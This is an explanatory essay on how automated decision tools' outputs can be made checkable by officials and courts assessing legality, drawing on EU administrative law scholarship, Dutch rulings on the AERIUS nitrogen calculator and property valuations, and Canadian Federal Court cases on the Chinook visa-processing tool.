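# Making AI outputs legible to the people who check whether they are lawful

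## What a person checking legality needs from an automated output

Public authorities, banks and armed forces use software to sort, score and recommend, but often a person still has to decide whether acting on the result would be lawful. An *assessor* is anyone responsible for deciding whether an output, or an act based on it, complies with the law. Assessors may be benefits officials, judges, bank compliance officers or military commanders. An *output* is whatever the tool gives its user, such as a database match, a score, a recommendation, a map marker or a paragraph of text.

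How much the software does varies a lot. In *Evolving AI-based automation*, a study of European administrative law, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) report that Norway has automated most tax decisions on individuals and more than 70% of applications to its state educational loan fund. Italy's energy regulator uses AI tools only to choose which companies its staff will scrutinise. The Italian arrangement is more common. Such tools are called *decision-support systems* because they inform or recommend while a person formally decides. Galetta and Hofmann warn of a trompe-l'oeil, in which an official signs a decision that the software has largely settled and that the official has virtually no means of double-checking.

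### How a legality check works

A legality check has four parts. The assessor finds the facts, states the conditions the law sets for the act (together, the *legality test*), decides whether the facts meet each condition, and makes sure the answer can be justified to someone else, usually the person affected or a court.

In an invented example, a municipality pays a benefit to anyone whose monthly income is below 1,500 euros and who has lived there for at least twelve months. An official must check that both conditions hold before granting the benefit, but can refuse it as soon as one fails.

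Even this rule calls for judgement at the third step, such as whether a one-off bonus counts as income for the month, or whether six weeks abroad with a sick parent interrupt residence. Programmers who automate the benefit have to build some answer into the software, which is why Galetta and Hofmann call the "indubitable" automated decision an illusion in public law. They also think it almost impossible to separate real discretion cleanly from the ordinary openness of legal language to interpretation.

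EU law emphasizes the first and last steps. Under the duty of care, an authority must base its decision on the most complete, accurate and reliable information possible. Under the duty to give reasons, it must tell the affected person enough to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and a reviewing court works from the same reasons. A refusal that is correct on the facts can therefore still be defective if nobody in the office can explain its basis.

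### Three qualities that come apart

An output is *legible* if the assessor has it in time and in a form that shows both its content and the basis for that content. It is *meaningful* if it is relevant to a condition of the legality test. It is *understandable* if assessors can use it, with their actual training, to reach and defend a conclusion. An output can have any one of these qualities without the other two, though people tend to conflate them under "transparency".

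Suppose that, a day before the deadline, the official's screen shows a score and its forty inputs, with each input's date, source and weight in log-odds (a scale many statistical models use to add up evidence). The output is complete and on time, so it is legible. But the inputs are things like the number of calls to the helpline, which has no bearing on income or residence, and the official has never worked with log-odds.

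Suppose the population register holds the date the applicant moved in. That entry is as meaningful as an output can be, since it could settle the residence condition by itself. But the official receives it a week after the decision went out, in codes without a key.

Finally, a note on the file reads "missed two appointments". Any official can understand it and could use it to justify an action such as sending a reminder letter. But the note gives no dates or source, and the benefit does not depend on appointments. This case is probably the most dangerous in a busy office, because officials may not notice that anything is missing from a note that is so easy to understand.

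### Four outputs for one application

A woman applies for a benefit in April, and an automated tool recommends refusing her application. The official can check different things depending on which of four outputs the tool produces.

| Output | Can the official check income? | Can the official check residence? |
|---|---|---|
| "Refused" | No | No |
| "Risk score: 0.83" | No | No |
| "Refused. Income 1,640 euros (employer's payroll return, March). Limit 1,500 euros." | Yes | No |
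| A fluent paragraph from a language model, without figures or sources | No, though it mentions income | No, though it mentions residence |

A bare refusal leaves the official to redo the case from the beginning. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that officials have the time to search every relevant database by hand, and expect them to try only in exceptional cases. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it *automation bias*, and experiments have tried to measure it. Some of what looks like bias may be the result of procedure, because a fresh investigation takes hours and the official has to justify the extra effort.

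Even in the best case, where a score of 0.83 means that 83 of every 100 applicants with that score turn out to be ineligible, the other 17 are entitled to the money, and the official can't tell from the score which group this applicant belongs to. The score also doesn't identify which condition she supposedly fails, and being probably ineligible is not a condition in the legality test.

The same score could be meaningful under a different test. If a statute allows the municipality to use risk to choose which files to inspect more closely, 0.83 is directly relevant to that choice. The official would still want to see the inputs, because one of them might be a *proxy*, an input that looks neutral but stands in for a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin where people of the same origin live close together. The EU's Charter of Fundamental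 Rights prohibits discrimination on such grounds, and Galetta and Hofmann conclude that authorities must ensure, and document, that software of any kind they use does not rely on them.

With the third output, the official can quickly compare 1,640 with 1,500 and open the payroll return. The official can then ask whether the return belongs to the right person, whether March included a bonus, and whether the rule means gross or net pay. Much of this depends on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone last checked it and who changed it. Without provenance, the official can only accept or distrust a figure. The output includes nothing about residence, which doesn't matter for a refusal. If the tool had recommended payment on the same kind of evidence, the official would have had to look up the move-in date separately.

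The official reads in the language model's courteous paragraph that the applicant earns more than the permitted level and has not lived in the municipality long enough. It is the only one of the four outputs that mentions both conditions, and the easiest to paste into a letter. But unless it gives figures and sources, it offers no more reason to believe that the conditions fail than the bare refusal does, and it takes longer to read. If it does give them, it becomes a longer version of the third output, and the official has to check every figure in the same way. In 2023, when some generative tools were starting to point to their sources, Galetta and Hofmann argued that the law should require them to do so.

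The paragraph may also have nothing to do with how the refusal came about. A *faithful explanation* states what actually produced the output, not just a plausible account of it. One approach under discussion in 2023 was to have a second program reconstruct a possible reason from a finished output. Galetta and Hofmann object that the "real" considerations may differ from the ones the second program has learned to treat as legitimate.

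How much it matters that the stated reason is faithful to how the tool reached its output depends on what the official is checking. If the payroll return does show 1,640 euros, and the rule does mean that figure, then the applicant fails the income condition whatever happened inside the tool. But if the official is checking for discrimination, and the tool treated the applicant's file more harshly because of her nationality, a true and sufficient reason added afterwards would conceal what the official needs to find. Faithfulness also matters more as discretion grows, because where several outcomes are lawful, a court also reviews the reason for choosing one of them.

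### Legibility, interpretability, explainability

The idea that data systems should be legible predates the current debate about AI. *Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2014) argues that data and the algorithms that analyse them should be "both transparent and comprehensible" to the people they concern. It treats transparency alone as insufficient, because someone can fully disclose a technical process without the people affected understanding its implications. As cookie notices show, it is fairly easy to tell people that a website collects data about them, but much harder to get them to understand the data and their implications.

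Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, brought this pairing of transparency and comprehensibility into the debate on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. They objected that algorithms are often both unknown and unintelligible to the individuals concerned, and that with machine learning even the organisation running the system may not understand it. Both qualities are needed, because publishing source code does not help people who cannot read it, and a clear summary can still leave the underlying process hidden.

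Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, doubt that the GDPR gives individuals any right to an explanation of automated decisions. Brkan and Bonnet (2020), in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR’s Quest for Explanation*, find such a right by reading several provisions together. A benefits official must justify a refusal whichever reading is correct, because that duty comes from administrative law, not data protection law.

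Malgieri and Comandé had the affected individual in mind as the reader. An official, by contrast, has a file, some training and a definite list of conditions to check. For officials, it helps to split Malgieri and Comandé's single notion in two, so that "legible" covers what the assessor can see and "understandable" covers what the assessor can do with it. "Meaningful" must be a separate requirement, because someone can fully disclose and clearly explain an irrelevant fact.

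Brkan and Bonnet report that computer scientists do not agree on their own vocabulary. In one workable division, *interpretability* means that a person can follow how a model turns inputs into results. *Explainability* means that some account of the model's results can be given, often with the help of a second, simpler model. *Faithfulness* is how closely that account matches the actual computation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Brkan and Bonnet cite, prefers inherently interpretable models because they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes.

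Legibility depends on both the output and its reader, and an output can be legible without the system that produced it being interpretable, or the reverse. A scoring rule that adds one point for each missed appointment and two for each late form is interpretable enough that the official could calculate the score by hand. But a total of seven does not show her which events produced it, and those events would be irrelevant to income and residence anyway. A neural network that reads scanned payslips may be quite opaque, but if its output is "1,640 euros, March payslip, page 2, line 7", the official can verify it in half a minute by looking at the page.

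Brkan and Bonnet also separate an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which describes why it was correct. Two popular techniques produce explanations rather than justifications. A *feature attribution* shows how much each input contributed to a model's result. A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the result, for instance that the tool would have recommended payment at 1,499 euros. This tells the official what income limit the tool applies. The official still needs the statute to check whether the law sets the same limit, and the payroll return to check whether the applicant really earned 1,640 euros. HIIG (2022), a Berlin institute for internet research, likewise observes that the statements developers want for debugging their models are less useful to someone who needs to challenge a decision.

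### Why the standard should not depend on the tool

Should an assessor accept less from a neural network than from a calculator, given that the network is harder to explain? The argument against runs like this:

1. The law puts the duty to decide lawfully on a person or an authority, and never on the tool.
2. The legality test for a given act is the same whichever tool the assessor uses.
3. To discharge the duty, the assessor needs grounds for believing that the relevant conditions hold or fail.
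4. So the assessor needs the same grounds whichever tool produced the output.

The first premise is fairly safe. Galetta and Hofmann point out that software may function like administrative rules in practice without being law, and an office that no longer knows its reasons cannot refer the court to its software supplier. The second is the central claim of their article, which applies the same requirements to expert systems (which follow rules that programmers wrote in advance), machine learning (which finds patterns in examples) and generative AI. The wording "income below 1,500 euros" stays the same when the municipality buys new software.

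The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which rests on the duties of care and of reason-giving and on the right to contest. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study of what legal experts require from explanations under the GDPR, starts from the presumption that nobody can contest an automated decision without some transparency about that particular decision. One objection is that a good enough track record is itself a ground for believing an output. If a tool has been right about income in 9,990 of its last 10,000 cases, an official seems to have some reason to believe it, and that may be enough to justify paying for the tool. But the track record gives an applicant nothing to dispute, even though hers may be one of the ten cases the tool got wrong.

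The conclusion requires grounds but leaves their form open. For example, a calculator can print its steps, and a language model can quote the register entry. The conclusion is also better read as setting a minimum than as requiring strict equality, because Galetta and Hofmann want the reasons for an automated decision to be *more* complete than usual. They think the office should disclose that it used a tool, what information the tool took into account and how the result influenced the decision.

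One objection is that some designs cannot supply the grounds. Galetta and Hofmann concede that it is in principle impossible to establish how a deep learning algorithm evaluates its data. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper on the legal rights to explanation, goes further and finds a "deep epistemological mismatch between legal and machine reasoning". It argues that lawyers expect causal and normative grounds but most machine learning systems can offer only correlations, so a right to an explanation reassures people without helping them. In a case on passenger data, the EU's highest court was similarly wary of systems that revise their own criteria.

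One reply is that if a tool cannot supply grounds for a decision, that is a reason not to use it for that decision, not a reason to lower the standard. The law does not excuse an official who refuses applications on a hunch just because hunches are hard to explain. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* observes that human deciders are neither infallible nor always fair, and that the law addresses this by setting standards against which others can evaluate their decisions. But doing without a tool can make decisions slower, and less accurate if the opaque model really is the better predictor. Galetta and Hofmann suggest that good administration might in some instances even require automation.

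The payslip reader suggests another, less demanding reply. An assessor often needs only a claim about a condition and a way to verify it. A thoroughly opaque system can provide both, so the grounds need not come from inside the model. Galetta and Hofmann similarly ask for a record of the data that went into each decision and how it relates to the outcome, which they expect to be more useful than any general description of how the software works.

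That reply covers many decisions, probably including most of those that depend on income, dates, addresses or identity. It works less well when the legal condition is itself a prediction, such as whether a borrower is likely to repay or a traveller is likely to pose a threat. The objection still applies in these cases, because there is no record like a payslip that can confirm the prediction, and the model's reasoning is a large part of the ground for the decision.

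### Not knowing how, and not seeing why

For predictive conditions, it helps to distinguish two defects of opaque models. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that critics have treated them as one. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for a person to grasp. It is *non-intuitive* when a person can see the rule but cannot give a sensible explanation of why it should hold.

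Their test for the first defect is whether someone could run the model in their head, from inputs to the right output. Four mathematical properties affect how easy this is. In a linear model, each extra euro of income shifts the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, more income always moves the score in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model of low dimension has few inputs. The municipality's rule is discontinuous, since the result can change abruptly at 1,500 euros, but it has only two inputs and one known threshold for each, so anyone can run it in their head.

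A finding about employees' web browsers illustrates the second defect. Employees who had installed a browser that did not come with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. A rule based on this finding would be easy to understand, and an employer could apply it immediately, but nobody could tell from the rule whether the correlation reflects initiative, some other unobserved trait, or coincidence.

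The two defects need different remedies. Describing the rules addresses inscrutability, which most laws and technical methods target. To judge whether the basis for a decision is defensible, a person also has to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas think that people usually fill this gap with intuition, which sometimes works. For example, a model trained on hospital records associated asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. The pattern was true in the data because asthmatics came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment, but anyone who knew a little medicine could see that asthma raises the risk. If the model had picked out skin cancer instead, nobody would have known how to interpret the result.

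People who rely on intuition also accept explanations too easily. Another well-known model told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had the snow, until they looked up the source. They suspect that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. A fluent explanation of a refusal may likewise convince the person checking it even if it is wrong.

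For the invented benefit, the legislature chose income and residence as the criteria, so a strong correlation between ineligibility and, say, applying on a Sunday evening would be no ground for refusal, however accurate. Non-intuitive patterns cause difficulty under open conditions such as creditworthiness or risk, where the law leaves the decider to work out what counts. For these cases, Selbst and Barocas propose documenting what the builders wanted to achieve and under what constraints, how that shaped the model, and how its outputs feed into final decisions. A lender that wants to maximise profit will train its model on a different target from one that wants to minimise defaults, and an assessor cannot tell from a score alone which target was used.

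Their article covers private companies, mainly under US credit law, and expressly excludes government use. The proposal seems to apply to public bodies too, if anything more strongly, since a public body has to show that it used its discretion for the purposes the statute allows. But it will not be enough by itself. In 2016, France gave people a right to learn the criteria and weightings behind algorithmic administrative decisions. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience unpromising, because the details of a system may do little to explain what happened in one person's case. An official who uses a predictive tool to apply an open condition therefore needs both the history of how its builders made it and the record of what data it used about this applicant.

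## Hidden assumptions in the Dutch nitrogen calculator

Dutch provincial officials had to predict whether a project would harm a protected nature site whenever a farmer, road builder or developer wanted a permit for a project that would add nitrogen to it. Under Article 6(3) of the EU's Habitats Directive, an authority may approve a project only once it is certain that the project will not harm the site's natural features. Nitrogen compounds from barns and exhausts can settle far from their source, where they acidify and over-fertilise the soil. In the Netherlands, 118 of the 162 protected sites already received too much nitrogen.

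The law required officials to calculate a project's effect with AERIUS, a government software package. AERIUS applies human-written formulas to data that people collected. It uses no machine learning, and the EU's definition of AI excludes simple rule-based software. Anyone could open AERIUS on a public website, along with 190 factsheets on its methods and data, but judges found in 2017 that outsiders could not check some of its most important assumptions.

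### A farm in Deurne

From July 2015, AERIUS was part of a national programme, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS). The government expected nitrogen deposition, the amount that settles on land, to fall, and it allocated part of the expected reduction in advance as room for new activity. Three AERIUS modules supported this. Monitor forecast the deposition on each hectare of each site, Calculator calculated how much a project would add, and Register tracked how much room remained.

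A farmer entered the planned animals and housing into Calculator and got a figure in moles of nitrogen (14 grams each) per hectare per year. The farmer could go ahead if the figure was no more than 0.05 moles. Up to 1 mole, a notification was normally enough, and above that the farmer needed a permit. For a permit application, an official checked whether the project would raise deposition above the level allowed by an earlier permit, or above the highest actual level from 2012 to 2014. If so, the project needed a share of the remaining room for deposition. If there was enough room, the official could grant the permit by referring to the ecological assessment of the programme as a whole.

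One such permit was for a new farm in Deurne with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs, which would add up to 2.99 moles (about 42 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year to a nearby bog. The official could count the animals and rerun the calculation. But average deposition in the Netherlands was 1,830 moles per hectare in 2012, and whether another 2.99 did any harm depended almost entirely on whether the rest would decline as forecast. The output was meaningful because deposition bears directly on the legal condition, but it was only partly legible because the official could not see what the forecast was based on.

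Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a group that protects the bogs, challenged this permit and five others. The judges had to decide whether the permits could be based on the programme's assessment, which needed to leave no reasonable doubt that the sites would be safe.

### What the judges could not find

In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, accepted that a six-year programme has to work with assumptions and margins, and it counted efficient, partly automated decisions as an advantage. But it feared that the system would be a "black box" to the people affected. Someone who cannot see the choices, data and assumptions behind a permit cannot check it, and so goes to court in a weaker position than the authority.

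The judges therefore required the ministers and state secretary behind the programme to publish the choices they had made and the data and assumptions they had used, in full, in time and without waiting for a request. This duty fell on them even though the province had issued the permits. Outsiders had to be able to assess the material, or have it assessed, and dispute it with reasons. The court needed the same material to review the permits.

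The 190 factsheets and related documents fell short of this in ways that readers can understand without knowing ecology. The programme assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year, and the province called this high figure a buffer in case deposition fell less than expected. But the programme did not state how much growth the government actually expected, so readers could not calculate the size of the buffer.

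A larger gap involved existing policy, which was supposed to deliver about four fifths of the fall in deposition by 2030. Ammonia emissions had dropped by almost 70% since 1990, yet the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The province replied that the forecast took this into account, but the judges found nothing in the documents that showed how.

Other assumptions had no traceable basis. One factsheet listed the percentage of farms expected to close in each province, which mattered because closures free up room. The provinces had supplied these percentages in 2014. The province cited a research report as part of the basis for them, but the judges could not derive the percentages from it. They also found no description of how AERIUS dealt with farmers moving animals closer to the bogs, which could raise deposition there even while the national total fell.

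The timing also mattered, because the province granted the permits in December 2015 but relied on an expert opinion from February 2016 to show that local differences in manure use were harmless.

The authority sometimes won when the grounds for its assumptions were visible. The Werkgroep cited an inspection campaign in which 59% of farms had broken the rules on air scrubbers, which remove ammonia from barn air. The judges still accepted this part of the forecast because newer rules provided for better checks.

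The Raad van State ordered seven sets of repairs and thought the ministers could probably make them. It let farmers use their permits at their own risk while the EU's Court of Justice answered questions about the Habitats Directive. In May 2019, after that answer, the Raad van State ruled that the programme could not support permits at all. The programme counted on benefits from future measures that were not yet certain, and better factsheets would not have fixed that.

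AERIUS stayed in use, but in January 2021 the same court told the infrastructure minister to explain better why the calculation for a motorway extension stopped five kilometres from the road. An official looking at the results would have seen no deposition beyond that distance and could easily have concluded that none occurred there, when its absence from the results was due to a modelling choice. The government later set a single calculation limit of 25 kilometres for all types of source.

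### Who loses when a property value cannot be checked

Benhadi (2019) complained in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* that law journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but wrongly ignored the part about automated decisions. The Dutch Supreme Court did take up that part in a property tax ruling of 17 August 2018. *Van black box naar glass box* (2023) explains how municipalities value homes every year with models that start from market data and the features of each property.

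The Supreme Court held that the duty applies whenever a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process and the person concerned wants to check it. The authority must then make the choices, data and assumptions open to inspection and verification. The court cited the 2017 ruling and repeated its "black box" argument about unequal parties. That ruling required the ministers to publish unasked, whereas here the duty arises when an owner wants to check. This seems reasonable for millions of separate values, most of which nobody disputes.

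In Dutch valuation disputes, the municipality has to make a plausible case that its value is not too high. If it cannot disclose the figures behind that value, it risks failing to do so, even if the owner has not proved the model wrong.

Owners still have to be persistent. In Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2022), a case before the Amsterdam court of appeal, an owner invoked the 2018 ruling and argued that the municipality's conduct had forced her to sue. The judgment includes the reasoning that an owner whose complaint about missing information goes unanswered can be expected to raise it again at the objection hearing, because the hearing is meant to bring out what the municipality needs to reconsider.

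An advocate general at Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), the office that advises the Supreme Court, considered what to do with an assumption that nobody can verify. One method of valuing a building starts from the cost of replacing it and deducts an amount for technical ageing. The deduction depends on the residual value, which is what the building will still be worth at the end of its life. The advocate general suggested looking for rules that would derive this value verifiably from market data. If that fails, it might be time to stop estimating the residual value and set it at zero. Zero is cruder, but anyone can check it, and it lowers the valuation, so the uncertainty doesn't count against the owner.

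Courts have applied similar reasoning to more complex software. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) discusses a 2020 judgment by the District Court of The Hague on a government system for flagging possible benefit fraud. The court quoted what the Raad van State (2018) had written about self-learning systems in its other role as adviser to the government. The Raad van State said that an authority cannot properly justify its actions if it relies even partly on such a system and the user does not understand why the system finds a link.

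It is hard to tell how much the 2018 ruling has helped homeowners. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that about four in ten objections to home valuations succeed at least in part, and that about 1% of all homes get a different value as a result. People who object are not a random sample, and the figures don't separate owners who found a doubtful assumption from owners who reported a fact about their home, such as the age of the kitchen. Some municipalities now publish a general account of their valuation tools and the choices behind them, but not the data on each house.

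### A record for each stage

The rulings settle what outsiders must be able to check, but give an authority little guidance on what to record during the process. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a method for deciding this, called *reviewability*. They take it from English administrative law, where judges mostly ask whether the process behind a decision was proper and seldom whether the outcome was right. An explanation of the model covers only part of that process, so they also want records of the human choices around the model. They focus mainly on machine learning, but consider the approach relevant to algorithmic systems in general.

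They divide the process into four stages:

- **Commissioning** covers the purpose of the system, the assessment of its likely effects, and procurement. Contracts should oblige suppliers to provide information for later checks, although trade secrets can limit what an authority may disclose.
- **Model building** covers the collection and preparation of data, and the training and testing of the model. AERIUS needed no training in this sense, but people still had to choose its inputs and test its results.
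- **Decision-making** covers deployment, use and consequences. The records should capture what staff actually did, since this often differs from the official procedure.
- **Investigation** covers audits and disclosure to outsiders.

The method gives a fairly short list for the Deurne permit. The first row concerns the programme's extra measures against ammonia, such as stricter standards for barns.

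| Stage | Record that the permit needs | Situation in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the programme counted on a cut of 6.4 kilotonnes of ammonia a year when the forecast was 13.4, and why this margin was enough | Both figures available, no grounds for the margin |
| Model building | Source and date of each input, and the treatment of conflicting measurements | Closure percentages without a basis, no account of the ammonia measurements |
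| Decision-making | Animals and housing entered, software version, result for each location, room deducted | Calculator could export its results, and Register held the deductions |
| Investigation | Actual deposition each year, and what the ministers changed in response | Figures up to 23 months late, no clear account of how corrections would work |

The permit official creates only the third of these records. That record seems to have caused the least trouble, but the permit was still open to attack because of the other three, which ministries and research institutes held. Even a careful file by the official cannot make up for a record missing from an earlier stage. A permit could at least cite a dated version of the programme's assumptions, so that a judge knows which ones applied at the time.

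Cobbe and colleagues use the term *unwitting opacity* for cases where the people responsible for a system don't think to record something. The closure percentages may well be an example. The judges did not suggest that anyone had hidden the basis for them. Each province may have sent in an estimate without keeping a note of how it had reached the figure.

### Does full publication bury the assessor?

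A permit official with a pile of applications will not read 190 factsheets. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything takes up storage, endangers privacy, and can itself create opacity by giving reviewers too much to sift through. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need, and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The Dutch judges' demand for publication "in full" covers only the choices, data and assumptions behind the decisions, so it conflicts with this advice less than it seems to.

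The nitrogen case gives little support to the objection as it applies to people who challenge a permit. A local conservation group with one legal adviser raised enough doubts to win most of its points about missing grounds, though independent experts also reported to the court and the process took 17 months. The group's problem was what the factsheets left out. A shorter set would have made this worse, particularly if the ministries had chosen what to include, because they would probably not have included an assumption whose importance they had overlooked.

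The objection is much stronger for the official, and the remedy is to organise the material by legal condition. The Deurne file could open with one page that names the condition, the forecast it depends on, and the few assumptions that could change the answer, each with its likely effect and a link to the full document. Existing policy was supposed to lower average deposition by 315 moles between 2012 and 2030. If the reduction were 10% smaller, the difference would be about 31 moles, ten times what the farm would add at the worst-affected spot. An official who saw those two numbers side by side would know to ask about the ammonia measurements before rechecking the number of cows. Neither the judges nor Cobbe and colleagues tested whether officials decide better with such a page, and someone would have to update it whenever the forecast changed.

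## Written reasons in Canadian visa refusals

The Dutch courts made authorities disclose what went into their calculations, but Canadian judges reviewing visa refusals have mostly examined the reasons officers write rather than the software behind the decisions. The Canadian rulings are a good test of the view that how a tool works doesn't matter as long as a person gives adequate reasons.

Most of these cases concern whether the applicant will leave Canada when the authorised stay ends. An officer must be satisfied of this before granting a visitor visa, study permit or work permit. No document can prove it, so officers predict it from the applicant's job, family, money and plans.

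### What officers see in Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, keeps its files in the Global Case Management System (GCMS). GCMS spreads each application over several screens, which load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. In 2018, IRCC staff built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays the same information in one window. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook uses no AI, does not make or recommend decisions, and lets some offices process up to 35% more applications.

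Officers receive applications in batches. One module of Chinook shows each applicant's details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and officers can open the submitted documents alongside it. Another module offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to the applicant. The decision and the reasons then go into GCMS.

| What the officer sees or writes | Where it comes from | What GCMS keeps |
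|---|---|---|
| Application details | GCMS | All of it |
| Working notes | The officer's own reminders, like post-it notes | Nothing |
| Risk indicators and keywords | Entries by experienced officers, about a suspicious trend or a wedding that makes a case urgent | A note, or "N/A" if there are none |
| Reasons for refusal | Standard sentences or the officer's own words | The final text |

Every day, IRCC deletes the material generated in Chinook. It also refuses to release some keywords because they could help people commit fraud, as IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) explains.

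The department's triage models are a separate system from Chinook. They sort visitor visa applications by complexity before an officer decides, and pick out routine ones for faster handling, such as those from certain people Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a system that never refuses an application or recommends refusal. Officers write some of the sorting rules, and machine learning finds others in past decisions, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The two systems are not completely separate, because Chinook displays notes from automated tools. IRCC's examples are harmless, such as a note that the applicant is a minor.

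### The Vavilov standard

Judges review visa refusals under the standard set in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). They usually ask whether a decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made the same decision. A reasonable decision shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility". A judge must be able to follow a coherent line of reasoning from the evidence to the result, and that reasoning must fit the facts and the law.

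Applicants challenging a refusal have to show that a flaw is central enough to make the decision unreasonable, and judges won't normally reweigh the evidence. Judges also presume that the visa officer considered everything in the file. Officers don't have to write much or mention every document, so two or three specific sentences can be enough.

### Challenges to the tool and challenges to the reasons

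The leading ruling on Chinook is *Haghshenas v. Canada*. An Iranian entrepreneur was refused a work permit to start a business installing and servicing elevators, and argued that a refusal made with Chinook could not be called reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input. The Federal Court (2023) found that an officer had made the decision and that the use of AI was irrelevant to whether the decision was reasonable. The judge wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

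The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which is not how IRCC describes Chinook, so the principle doesn't seem to depend on the tool being a simple spreadsheet. But this was also an easy case, because the officer's notes gave two reasons that anyone could check against the business plan: a projected first-year profit of more than $540,000 without any evidence of clients, and a budget that left out warehouse space.

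Other challenges to Chinook itself have failed for lack of evidence. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes *Raja* (2023), in which the applicant could not show that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) reports that a claim of "mass refusal" failed in *Kamyab* in January 2026.

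Applicants do better when they challenge the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook, and Karas and Asadi report that the judge set the refusal aside as illogical. The same judge warned in *Khosravi* (2023) that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

In *Mirrajaby*, a woman and her son applied to visit her husband in Canada for two weeks. The officer refused both in identical words, almost all of them from a template that still contained the phrase "if applicable". The Federal Court (2025) did not object to templates as such, but set the refusals aside because nothing in them explained why the family's detailed financial documents were insufficient. The judgment doesn't mention Chinook, and the judge did not need to know whether the officer had used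 it.

*Mehrara* (Federal Court, 2024) examined the Chinook software in the most detail. An Iranian woman who had run a production workshop wanted to study management in Canada so that she could set up a new one. The court set aside the refusal because the officer failed to see a "logical progression" in this, although her study plan explained it in detail. It rejected her requests for Chinook's spreadsheets and working notes, and for an end to the presumption that officers using Chinook have read everything. On the working notes, the judge reasoned that an officer's passing thoughts are marginally relevant at most, because the court reviews the reasons the officer finally gave.

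*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, says that under *Mehrara* applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology. However, the judge thought that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly where an application carries risk indicators.

Winning in court does not guarantee a better decision next time. Fateh's *When Justice Requires Persistence* describes two of his clients, parents from India who wanted to visit their children at Canadian universities and colleges. IRCC refused them three times, and the second and third refusals each came after it had settled a court case by agreeing to reconsider. In March 2026, a judge set aside the third refusal because the officer had not dealt with their strong ties to India, and awarded them $1,000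 in costs. The judge cited a letter from CILA, an association of immigration lawyers, about officers refusing a growing number of reconsidered applications on the same grounds as before.

Applicants and refugee claimants brought more than 28,000 immigration cases to the court in 2025, up from about 6,400 in 2020, according to Moving2Canada (2026). Checking reasons this way therefore takes up a lot of judges' time, though the increase doesn't prove that decisions have got worse.

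### Why legal reasons might be enough

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue in *What's in the Box?* that the law is right to concentrate on reasons. An explanation in administrative law has to give the legal grounds, the important facts, and the points that connect them, including any judgement the official exercised. Their example is a Danish parent who claims compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses because the illness is not "serious", the parent needs to know what counts as serious and why this illness falls short. They argue that a description of an algorithm's calculations would be as useless to the parent as an accurate description of the caseworker's neurons.

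A legal explanation gives the legal basis for a decision, not its causes. Slosser (2022) points out in *Thoughts on the Black Box* that the law has never required officials to explain how their brains produced a decision or how they overcame their own biases. It protects people by letting them challenge the decision on its legal basis. Anyone who demands more from software has to explain why the human standard is too low, and a stricter rule could keep out tools that help officials decide faster and more consistently.

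A worry is that officials will sign whatever the software drafts. Olsen and colleagues reply that this is a problem only if the drafts are legally worse than what people would have written alone. They propose an "administrative Turing test" to check this continually. In Slosser's version, a person and a program each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official who doesn't know which is which finalises the more convincing one. This should catch vague or mistaken drafts, but not a draft that gives a good reason other than the one that produced the result, because the senior official couldn't tell that reason from the real one.

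Slosser limits the argument to routine written casework with many similar precedents, and admits that it assumes officials' current explanations are meaningful enough. The Canadian rulings make that assumption look doubtful. He describes a typical refusal as standard text plus a vague statement that the information did not fit the criteria, which is roughly what the judge rejected in *Mirrajaby*. The argument is more convincing if "the human standard" means what courts require rather than what offices usually send.

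### What a true reason can leave out

The comparison with a brain works for an officer's own thinking but works less well once a machine has sorted the file, because the result reaches the officer from outside, like a colleague's note. The judge in *Mehrara* dismissed the officer's thoughts as marginal but checked whether any risk indicators were outside information that belonged in the court record. There were none in that file.

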